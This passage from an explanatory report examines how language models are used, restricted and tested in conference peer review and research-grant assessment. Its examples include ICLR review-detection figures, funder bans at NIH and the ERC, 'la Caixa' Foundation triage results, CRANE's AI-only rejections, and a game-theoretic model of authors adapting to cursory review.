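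The organisers could look for such an effect in their existing data. They could measure novelty by the distance between abstracts, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check whether the policy affected the most novel tenth of papers differently from the rest. That tenth would include about 170 of the papers that moved to the conservative policy, so the estimated effect on their acceptance would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The ICLR 2025 trial had larger groups, and the same analysis there would have a margin of about 6 points. Either analysis could therefore detect a large penalty but would probably miss a small one.

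Area chairs' use of language models may matter as much as reviewers' use. ICML gave area chairs no specific rules on language models, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used one. Of the 72 who described their use, nearly half had a model combine the reviewers' opinions. Such a summary could play down the opinion of the only reviewer enthusiastic about an unconventional paper, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

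NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that could provide better evidence. Under the published plan, each volunteer reviewer is randomly assigned, for each paper, to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. NeurIPS also logs the conversations, so researchers could see whether a reviewer changed their opinion of an unusual paper while talking to the model. NeurIPS has not yet published results.

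### How many reviews come from models

Outside the trials, estimates of use vary widely because they measure different things. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI in peer review. In the ICML survey, 50.5% of reviewers had used a model during that year's process. Both figures cover anyone who used a model at all, including for grammar or background reading, and the respondents may not be typical.

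Baumann and colleagues used labels from Pangram's detector, which marked 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews (15,899 of 75,800) as fully AI-generated. Pangram, which sells the detector, tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced many of them, and found that it mislabeled about 1 in 1,000 human reviews as lightly AI-edited. At that rate, 75,800 human reviews would produce about 76 false labels, far too few to explain the result. It is harder to tell from the text whether a model wrote a review or heavily edited it.

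*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) found a higher figure using a different detector, MELD, and a broader definition that includes text a model has written or edited. MELD flagged close to 45% of the ICLR 2026 reviews. It also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so many of the reviewers who wrote the flagged ICLR reviews may have formed their own opinions.

Gusev had a language model list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. Two ICLR reviews of the same paper shared an average of 0.61 problems in 2026 and 1.10 in 2027. The overlap rose from 12.0% to 21.3% of the problems in the shorter list. Each review still raised about seven problems, but three reviewers together raised 19.0 different problems, down from 19.9.

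Model use probably explains part of this. Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Style alone doesn't explain the similarity, since having a model rewrite human reviews raised their measured overlap by less than 1 point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, either because some model use goes undetected or for an unrelated reason.

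Gusev counted problems but not praise, so two reviewers who list the same faults might still disagree about whether the idea is worth publishing.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated and human-written reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that the AI-generated ones put less weight on clarity, relevance and impact, and more on reproducibility, scalability and practical application. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) compares AI-assisted and unassisted reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Gusev cites it as finding that assisted ICLR reviews mention originality less often.

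We would expect this pattern if models pushed reviewers towards work whose merits are easy to demonstrate. An early idea may be important long before anyone can show that it scales. However, these reviewers were not randomly assigned to use a model. Those who let one write their review may have been less interested in the paper or less familiar with its field, and might have had little to say about its importance anyway. The results also cover only the topics that the reviews discussed, not their scores.

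### What conferences and journals allow

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading conferences on artificial intelligence and language processing and at 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule for reviewers | Conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Use prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
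| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences that allow some uses of language models mostly permit help with language. The medical journals are more concerned with confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 that allow some use forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. One conference, AAAI, and one journal, IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging, run their own systems.

Some venues restrict reviewers' use of language models while providing a tool of their own. The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 forbids reviewers to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", which does not rule out the model in the conference's own experiment. Kim and colleagues report that the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research is introducing a model reviewer that assesses only soundness. This uses the model where the evidence for it is strongest and leaves people to judge importance.

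The Journal of Clinical Investigation (JCI) bans reviewers from using AI altogether. In a November editorial, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) give confidentiality as the first of two main reasons. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript shares unpublished work with a company that may use it to train its models. Private or local tools reduce this risk, but the journal cannot check which tool a reviewer has used, and the manuscript could still influence the tool's later answers to the same reviewer.

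The second reason, which the editors call perhaps the most important, is that they want the reviewer's own opinion, based on firsthand experience, and could get a model's assessment themselves. Jackson and colleagues also tell reviewers not to use AI to comment on matters outside their expertise, so reviews of research that combines distant fields lose the possible benefit of a model's broader training. The ban also applies to editors who assess manuscripts, although the journal uses software to check some images for manipulation.

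ICLR allowed reviewers at its 2026 conference to use a language model for any purpose if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After complaints about poor machine-written reviews, ICLR announced in November 2025 that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organisers then ran two AI-text detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written.

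ICLR later explained that it did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model for help with writing but whose judgments were sound. Area chairs therefore treated a flag as one sign of possible low quality, like an unusually short review, and ICLR planned to drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews. Such checks can catch invented references and careless reading. They are less likely to catch an accurate, detailed review that underrates the importance of a new idea, whether a person or a model wrote it.

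## Funders' rules and trials of AI in grant review

Many large funders forbid reviewers from using language models to judge proposals. They introduced the first such rules in 2023, mainly to protect applicants' unpublished ideas. Applications have risen steeply since then, and some of the same funders are now testing models themselves. Two programmes have gone further and used models to decide which applications specialists would read.

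### More applications than reviewers can handle

Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research is funded and evaluated. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that the growth ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Because the growth began soon after ChatGPT appeared, the researchers think applicants' use of AI explains a significant part of it, but they accept that some of it may have other causes.

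The causes of a recent rise in applications to the European Research Council (ERC), an EU funder, are hard to separate. The ERC received 7,710 applications in its latest call for Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. But it had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it. The planned budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, enough for about 373 grants. The success rate would then be 4.8%, compared with roughly 8.7% in the previous round.

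NIH has responded to a similar rise by discussing fewer applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that more than 35,000 applications were under review for the January 2027 funding round. In most meetings, panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of them instead of the usual half. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without a discussion. The change probably makes it harder for one enthusiastic reviewer to win over a panel, since fewer divisive applications will be discussed.

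Funders can also handle the volume of applications without AI. The ERC planned to make low-scoring applicants wait longer before reapplying, but dropped the idea for its 2027 calls after researchers objected. UKRI piloted distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call assess each other's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. The pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

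Overloaded human reviewers may themselves favour safe projects. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two proposals about AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers, which has no dataset or agreed measure of success. The other concerns a widely used English-language system, and its applicants already have data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible, but if it always decides that way, the first language will stay poorly studied because it lacks earlier research. A model used for triage would make this worse only if it gave feasibility more weight than the panel does.

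### What reviewers may do

NIH was one of the first funders to act. Its notice *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (June 2023) barred reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or write critiques. The notice has no end date, and its only exception is for accessibility tools that the reviewer has reported beforehand. NIH's reason is confidentiality. To get a useful critique, a reviewer has to give the tool detailed information about the application, and nobody can guarantee where that information will go.

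The US National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in December 2023 with a narrower rule. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals or review records to "non-approved" tools, and treats anything uploaded to a tool outside NSF's firewall as public. NSF thought no tool then available met its standards, so the rule in effect banned sharing proposals with any of them, but NSF can approve a tool later without changing the rule. NSF also worried that the sources and accuracy of a model's output are not always clear.

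UKRI's policy, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, lets reviewers and panellists use generative AI only to refine their language. They may not enter any part of an application into an AI tool, or use one to understand, summarise or evaluate an application. UKRI explains that it chooses assessors for their expertise and values their "unique perspectives". It launched the policy in September 2024, and the policy still applied in July 2026.

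The ERC has the most detailed rules. It barred its reviewers from using generative AI for evaluation in December 2023, and in March 2026 it announced new guidelines based on two separate principles, confidentiality and non-delegation (ERC, 2026). Non-delegation means that reviewers must do the evaluating themselves. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), reviewers may use AI to polish their language and search for background on a topic. They may not have a model write a first draft, even if they intend to revise it, or ask a model whether their review has missed anything important.

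Other funders have settled at different points:

- Estonian Research Council (2025) bans generative AI from reviewing altogether, for reasons of confidentiality.
- The Australian Research Council lets assessors use it for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability, but not to help form an opinion, as Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council* reports.
- The British charity Wellcome forbids reviewers to enter its confidential applications into such tools, according to Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*.
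- The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) is more permissive. SNSF's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* allow AI assistance if the reviewer switches off permanent storage and training, and discloses the use.

The Swiss rule also requires reviewers to form their own opinion of the proposal and the applicant before using AI to polish the text or search the literature. This should make a model's output less likely to shape that opinion, although SNSF can't easily check whether reviewers followed the order.

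### When the funder runs the model

These rules reflect concerns about confidentiality, responsibility for the judgment, and the quality of the judgment. A funder can remove most of the confidentiality concern by running a model on its own machines, as UKRI did when it let Thelwall and colleagues test models on its applications offline. NIH's published reasons for its ban would hardly apply to such a system, but the ban makes no exception for one.

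This security may require using a weaker model, because the leading models run on their developers' computers. The Estonian Research Council considered building its own system but found that systems developed specifically for Estonia performed considerably worse than large language models. It chose language models in closed environments, where confidentiality depends partly on the provider keeping its promises. The ERC accepts a similar arrangement for a university's internal system if the contract prohibits storage by the provider, use for training and unauthorised access.

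The ERC's second principle applies wherever the model runs, so even a reviewer using a model on a private computer may not substitute its summary for reading the proposal, or ask it to determine whether the idea is new. A funder that openly adds a model to its process, unlike a reviewer who secretly hands over the work, deceives nobody about who made the judgment, but somebody still has to answer for a rejection. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, therefore distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it, and recommends mandatory human review whenever a model's output could exclude an applicant.

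Concerns about quality also don't depend on whose machine runs the model. Better models could resolve these concerns, but only tests on real proposals can show whether they do. UKRI lists originality and bias among the areas in which generative AI poses risks, but UKRI, NIH, NSF and the ERC don't base their bans on evidence that models undervalue unconventional research. A funder could meet every confidentiality requirement and still run a triage system that rejects too many speculative projects.

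Bans on reviewers using AI are also hard to enforce, as the violations at ICML showed. In September 2026, the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation reported a "justified suspicion" that reviewers had used AI to write reviews that fit scores decided in advance, according to the Croatian news site srednja.hr. The foundation had received 440 applications in one call and 173 in another, which the committee thought was close to the limit of its capacity to evaluate them. The committee did not say how many reviews it suspected.

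If the committee is right, reviewers chose the scores themselves and used a model only to write the justifications. A reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar idea could then have a model list respectable objections that the reviewer had not thought of. The applicant would have little chance of answering the real reason for the low score.

### Tools that do not judge merit

Many funders already use AI for tasks that involve less judgment. Funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway use it to find suitable reviewers, according to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). A program that always finds the closest expert might lower scores somewhat, because evaluators in the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. In Portugal, AI-supported checks of claims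 for energy-efficiency reimbursements raised reviewers' productivity by around 20%, according to Technopolis Group. The Research Council of Finland uses machine learning for analysis but not to review applications or make funding decisions.

The US government is considering an AI tool to identify grants that do not fit the president's priorities. According to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*, budget director Russell Vought told a congressional hearing that his office was working on the technology but that he did not think it had awarded a contract yet. He said agency officials would still make the decisions. Because the tool would assess political fit, its results would not show how models judge scientific merit.

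### Triage at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The longest-running triage system for which detailed results exist belongs to the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona that funds health research in Spain and Portugal. In 2025, three language models flagged 122 of 714 applications as having little chance of success, according to the news article *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two human reviewers checked the flagged applications and reinstated 46, so 76 were eliminated. The other 638 went to specialists, and 34 of them received funding. The foundation's *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million* (2025) confirms the figures of 714 applications and 34 funded projects.

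The system uses three small models rather than the chatbots found in most tests of model reviewers. Developers had first trained these models on biomedical text. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who include staff of the foundation and its contractors, report that they then trained the models on the full texts of earlier applications to the programme and the scores specialists had given those applications. Each model only sorts an application into a bottom, middle or top class according to its resemblance to earlier ones. It writes no review and applies no stated criteria. In 2023 the bottom class meant an expected score below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8, and the top class a score above 6.19.

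The system flags an application only if all three models put it in the bottom class. This protects applicants less than three independent checks would. In a 2022 trial with 546 applications, at least one model put 216 in the bottom class, and all three put 116 there. Each model put about 30% of the applications in the bottom class on average, so if their results had been independent, all three would have overlapped on only about 15. Some of the overlap must come from applications that really were weak, but the models were also trained on the same scores and are likely to share mistakes.

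Models trained on past scores can reproduce earlier reviewers' preferences. If those reviewers gave low scores to projects without preliminary data, the models will learn to put such projects in the bottom class, even if the foundation now wants to take more risks. The foundation checked its earlier evaluations for biases such as those related to gender or geography and found no evidence of any, but this does not show whether reviewers treated unconventional research fairly. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag a good proposal because it is too unusual or innovative compared with earlier projects, and leave it to the human reviewers to recognise its value.

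The yearly retraining could strengthen the effect. Rejected applications never get a specialist's score, but the team planned to use them as further examples of the bottom class. If the system wrongly removed an unusual project one year, the models would then learn to remove similar projects the next year.

### How much the human check reveals

In the 2022 trial, every application also went through the normal selection, so the foundation could see what the models would have cost it.

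| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Reinstated by human reviewers | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Removed | 86 (on paper only) | 63 | 76 |

One of the 86 applications that the system would have removed in 2022 went on to win funding. At the programme's usual success rate of about 5% to 7%, 86 applications chosen at random would have included four to six winners, so the system was much better than chance at keeping projects that the foundation would go on to fund. But the models had been trained on the programme's past scores, and the specialists who chose the winners worked for the same programme. The result shows that the models can predict the programme's decisions, but not whether those decisions were right.

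The lost winner's description differed greatly from those that normally succeed in the programme, and some specialists had doubted the project because they thought its impact would be too local. Two human reviewers had seen the flag and agreed that the application should be rejected. The human reviewers also rejected a second eventual winner, one of 13 applications they had received that none of the three models had flagged. That project was unlike the usual successful one too. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but both the models and the people made the kind of mistake one would expect if triage favoured familiar work.

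None of the applications that human reviewers reinstated in the first two years won a grant. None of the 30 reinstated in 2022 reached the interviews, and only one of the 35 reinstated in 2023 did. The reviewers were experienced evaluators who knew what the programme usually funds, which may have made them less likely to reinstate applications that were different. They also knew that an algorithm had flagged the applications, and some worried that this would influence them. The foundation asked them to reinstate an application whenever they had reasonable doubt, because removing a good project does more harm than sending a poor one to review.

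Since 2023 the foundation has learned less about its errors, because removed applications no longer go to specialists. Nobody can know how many of the 76 it removed in 2025 would have won. Reviewers reinstated 38% of the flagged applications that year, but that figure is not an error rate. They did not give unflagged applications the same quick check, so the foundation cannot tell whether they would have treated those differently. If they would have rejected half of those too, their agreement with the models would be weak evidence that the models were right.

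The foundation could get better evidence by sending some of the removed applications to specialists who do not know about the flag. It would need to look at the specialists' scores rather than at funding alone, because winners are rare. Even if all 76 had gone to review and none had won, the true success rate of such applications could still be as high as about 4%, close to the 4.8% average for all applicants that year. The scores would still reflect the programme's preferences, so the foundation would also need a separate rating of originality to see whether the models remove unconventional projects more often.

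Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' main concern was that, as of 2024, applicants could not appeal against a removal or resubmit with the reviewers' feedback. EU data-protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The human check is meant to satisfy that right, but the authors call it superficial. Some reviewers also doubted that the savings were worth the effort and suggested a lottery among the applications that passed the first screening, which would at least treat familiar and unfamiliar ideas alike. The foundation declined, partly because about 30% of the applications that reach specialists are still immature.

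### A cybersecurity call with no human check

CRANE is a UK cybersecurity research network funded by a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It used AI to reject half of the applications to its 2026 call before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September.

In its June call document, CRANE (2026) had warned applicants that the network might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals" and said it would keep the proposals confidential. It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. A panel could still rank the surviving half, but an applicant who read those promises would hardly have expected a rejection for which no reviewer was accountable.

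The small grants and short timetable were a practical reason for a quick first sorting. The call offered about £580,000 in total, with grants of £10,000 to £50,000 for projects of up to nine months, and CRANE planned to announce the results six weeks after the deadline. Several specialist reviews of a £10,000 proposal can cost a noticeable fraction of the grant. But the same reasoning would support a lottery or a short human reading, neither of which would have required applicants to trust an untested model.

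CRANE's call welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals", but asked applicants to ground them in a genuine use case or practical need. Of the seven assessment criteria, one combined research quality with novelty. Others covered deliverability, credible outputs and value for money, all of which a conventional project can demonstrate more easily. CRANE did not publish weights for the criteria. Giving them equal weight could easily lead a model or a human reviewer to rate a modest project with a complete plan above an adventurous one.

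Rejecting half of the applications also requires far more accuracy than removing a tenth, as "la Caixa" does. If the CRANE tool's scores had correlated with expert scores at only 0.26, as Gemma 3 27B's did on UKRI applications, it would have rejected about a third of the applications that experts would place in the top tenth. With a correlation of 0.6, it would still have rejected about a tenth of them. Both estimates assume roughly normally distributed scores, and the tool's real accuracy could be higher or lower.

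After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to review every application again, starting on 5 October, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). People will now assess the applications that the AI rejected, which could produce evidence that the "la Caixa" system no longer can. For a fair comparison, the new reviewers should not know which applications the AI rejected, and CRANE would need to publish how many of those applications finally won funding.

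UKRI's policy would have barred its own reviewers from doing what the tool did. But the policy covers UKRI's own funding opportunities, and CRANE ran this call with money from a UKRI grant, so it is unclear whether the policy applied. A funder that wants consistent rules would have to extend them to the networks that distribute its money.

### Trials on past applications

UKRI wants to at least halve grant processing times in its own competitions by 2031. In October 2026 it began to introduce eight measures to speed up decisions and adapt to generative AI. Most of them rely on people. UKRI will limit applications to some calls, concentrate money for government priorities on larger and longer grants, let programme directors choose how to assess each call, interview applicants for higher-risk awards, and use distributed peer review more often. It will also test a first triage by its own staff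 and a method that weights several criteria separately.

The eighth measure is to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed unit that studies how research works, will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose a grant because of this trial. Unlike live triage, it can also show how many of the funded projects a model would have removed, because all of the applications went through the full process.

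A retrospective trial judges a model against the panel's past decisions, so it cannot reveal a bias that the panel and the model share. Funders publish summaries of the projects they support, so a model's training data may include the funded projects but not the rejected ones, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. UKRI could learn more by looking separately at the funded projects that were considered risky at the time. If a model would have removed 10% of the conventional winners but 25% of the risky ones, that would be direct evidence of a bias against risky projects relative to the panel, even if overall agreement was high.

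UKRI has also opened data on up to 2,000 grant proposals to researchers studying AI in peer review, Chemistry World reports. In one UKRI-funded project, a team led by the Open University is testing models in four roles on real applications, both funded and unfunded. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, the models screen out low-quality proposals, act as a third reviewer, combine other reviewers' opinions, and score single criteria such as originality or rigor. The last role is the most useful for studying speculative work, because a separate originality score would show whether a model rates an original idea as unoriginal or rates it as original but gives that too little weight in the total.

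The Estonian Research Council is running a similar experiment, even though it forbids its reviewers to use generative AI. In November 2026, Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, objected that the council had not explained what task the AI would perform or how the results would be judged, ERR News' *Prorector* reports. Moora asked the council to examine the effects on different fields and methods, and to make sure that "innovative, high-risk or unconventional research ideas" get a fair evaluation. Moora also warned that applicants could find it harder to challenge a decision if nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it.

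Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, replied that the work was a trial run with projects that people had already evaluated. Before including a project, the council had the principal investigator check that no one on the team objected. Tõnnisson said the experiment was meant to examine precisely the risk that AI favours familiar ideas over original ones, and to find out which criteria it handles badly. The council expected its first conclusions before Christmas and had not decided whether to use AI in real evaluations.

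The council's comparison of AI and human assessments will answer Moora's question only if separate experts, who know neither set of scores, also rate the projects' originality. That would avoid the halo effect that may have influenced Machado's study of Austrian proposals. The sample would also need to include enough rejected projects.

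## How authors and applicants adapt to their reviewers

In most tests of model reviewers, people wrote the papers or proposals without knowing that a model would judge them. But researchers who expect a certain kind of review can change how they write, and even which projects they take on. A small bias towards safe work could therefore grow, because fewer people would submit riskier work.

### A game between authors and reviewers

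Liu and colleagues model this process mathematically as a game in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful review, in which they try to understand and check the main claims, and low-effort review, in which they rely on easily seen signs of quality such as presentation, familiar methods or an automated score. Both people and language models can do either kind.

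Acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work costs 0.2. An author's expected payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost.

| | Careful review | Cheap review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If a share y of reviews is cursory, acceptance-oriented work yields an average return of 0.35 + 0.2y, and exploratory work yields 0.45 − 0.2y. Authors do better with acceptance-oriented work when y exceeds 0.25, even if most reviews are still careful. If both kinds of work required the same resources, the threshold would be 0.5.

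Acceptance-oriented papers are quicker to produce, so when more authors write them, reviewers have more to read and low-effort review saves them more time. The advantage of low-effort review over careful review is −0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the share of acceptance-oriented authors, so reviewers prefer low-effort review once x exceeds one half.

People gradually switch to whichever practice gives them a higher payoff. If the shares of acceptance-oriented research and low-effort review both start below their thresholds, everyone ends up doing exploratory research and careful review. If both start above, everyone ends up doing acceptance-oriented research and low-effort review. When only one share starts above its threshold, the outcome can depend on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. Both end states are stable because nobody gains by changing alone. For example, when all review is low-effort,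 an author who returns to exploratory research gets a payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.55.

The conference accepts 65% of submissions in either state, so its acceptance rate does not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues value an accepted exploratory paper at 1 and an acceptance-oriented one at 0.6, so the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If they had valued an acceptance-oriented paper at 1.2, the value per submission would have risen to 0.78 with the same behaviour.

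### What the result depends on

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so the 25% threshold is not an estimate for any real conference. It is not comparable to the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated, since both models and people can write careful or low-effort reviews. The game is also not evidence that model reviewers favour safe work, because Liu and colleagues assume that low-effort review favours it.

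The same result would follow from the weaker assumption that low-effort reviews accept both kinds of work equally often. Acceptance-oriented work would still be the better choice for authors once more than half of reviews were low-effort, because it takes less effort to produce. Reviewers could therefore drive out exploratory work by failing to recognise its merits, even if they didn't prefer the alternative.

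The game's assumption that careful reviewers accept exploratory work 20 percentage points more often than acceptance-oriented work is more doubtful. If the difference were less than 10 points, it would not make up for the extra effort, and authors would abandon exploratory work even if every review were careful. Experts in the medical-school grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied gave very novel proposals lower scores, so some human reviewers may already favor exploratory work too little to sustain it. If so, less careful review would speed up a decline that had already begun.

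Faster writing can have the same effect. An author who produces two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes earns 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper. About 1.3 papers would be enough to earn more. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who started using language models posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar researchers who did not, depending on the repository. An increase of that size would make acceptance-oriented papers the better choice in the game, but only if researchers doing exploratory work did not speed up as much.

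Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, looked for evidence of such feedback in 230 publications and institutional records. There is good evidence that AI speeds up the production of papers, that venues use it in reviewing, and that authors can raise a model's scores without improving the science. Much less is known about how authors respond to new rules, or whether today's papers and reviews shape later AI systems. Most of the evidence concerns a single step, because studies rarely follow the whole cycle.

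### AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF

Some of the best evidence on applicants comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They obtained about 5,700 confidential NIH and NSF proposals, including unfunded ones, from two large US universities and added about 131,000 public awards. All had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

To estimate AI involvement, researchers took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. This showed which words become more or less common when a model rewrites a text. If a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of rewritten ones and 4% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, the best estimate is that a fifth of the new sentences came from a model, because 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The actual method finds the share that best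 fits the frequencies of many words together. From 2023 on, individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with a share near zero and one with around 10% to 15%.

To measure distinctiveness, the researchers represented each abstract as a list of numbers and calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They compared proposals and awards from the same investigator, allowing for field, year and the amount of money. The table shows the difference between high and low AI involvement (the 75th and 25th percentiles).

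| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | about 4 percentile points lower | about 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | about 4 percentage points higher | no clear difference |
| Papers from funded projects | about 5% more | no clear difference |
| Highly cited papers | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Models might make abstracts sound alike without changing the ideas. Qian and colleagues tested this by measuring the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The wording changed a lot, but average distinctiveness barely changed at either agency. This suggests that the AI-assisted proposals contained more familiar ideas. The test is not conclusive, because the average could stay the same if rewriting made unusual abstracts more typical and ordinary ones more distinctive. The test would also have to detect a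 small effect, since 5 percentile points near the middle of a normal distribution is only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

The study also doesn't show that AI caused the change. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use a model more often when a project is routine. When they estimated AI involvement with Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link between AI involvement and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant, though the results with Claude and Llama were broadly similar to the original ones.

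Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that NIH and NSF both rely on human peer review as far as the team knows, and NIH forbids its reviewers to use language models. The higher success rate of AI-assisted proposals at NIH is therefore presumably evidence of what human reviewers reward. Qian suggests that they may favour incremental projects that will reliably produce papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that template, but calls this speculation. The proposals might also have done better because they were clearer. At NSF, AI-assisted proposals were also less distinctive but had no advantage, so familiar ideas do not seem to do better everywhere.

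*LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli, 2026) studied all company applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Proposals that relied heavily on machine-written text received lower scores and were less likely to win funding. But when companies resubmitted the same proposal with AI assistance, the assistance did not appear to lower its score. Younger and less innovative companies used AI more, which probably explains much of the overall difference.

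Using language models as reviewers could give applicants another reason to use AI. Recent models scored machine-written physics plans about a point higher than human-written ones, while physicists rated the two equally.

### When almost every proposal looks excellent

Applicants' use of AI may also make proposals harder to tell apart. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that the share of proposals below the 70% quality threshold for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships fell from about 20% in earlier years to about 5% in the latest round. In the 2025 call, 15,836 of 16,836 proposals passed the threshold and 1,610 were selected for funding (NKS MSC, *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*). The programme gave a quality label to 9,847 applicants who scored 85% or more, about six for every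 grant (European Commission, *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers*). Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 received no funding (Science|Business, *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*).

AI is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but Munger reports in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the scores were steady from 2018 to 2024 and jumped only in 2025. The Commission attributes the 64% rise in applications that year to researchers based outside the EU. That could explain why there were more proposals, but not by itself why so many scored highly.

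Bunched scores are less reliable even if reviewers work as carefully as before. If reviewers' errors and differences between proposals contribute equally to the variance of the scores, reliability is 0.5. If AI assistance then halves the spread of apparent quality, the variance due to those differences falls to a quarter of its former size, and reliability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. A very high cutoff is also bad for speculative projects. When 97 points may not be enough, an applicant can lose the grant because a reviewer deducted three points for risk.

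Polished language has also lost value as a sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among preprints from 2023 and 2024, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication if the preprint showed no signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance if it did. They found the same reversal in human reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Complexity in an AI-assisted paper may partly reflect how much of it the model wrote, and authors with weaker results may rely on models more. Human reviewers may need to adjust more than model reviewers, whose scores hardly changed when an experimenter made the vocabulary and syntax of papers more elaborate.

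The same study also found that researchers who adopted language models went on to cite newer and less-cited work, and more books. AI could therefore broaden what researchers read even while making their proposals more like what funders already support.

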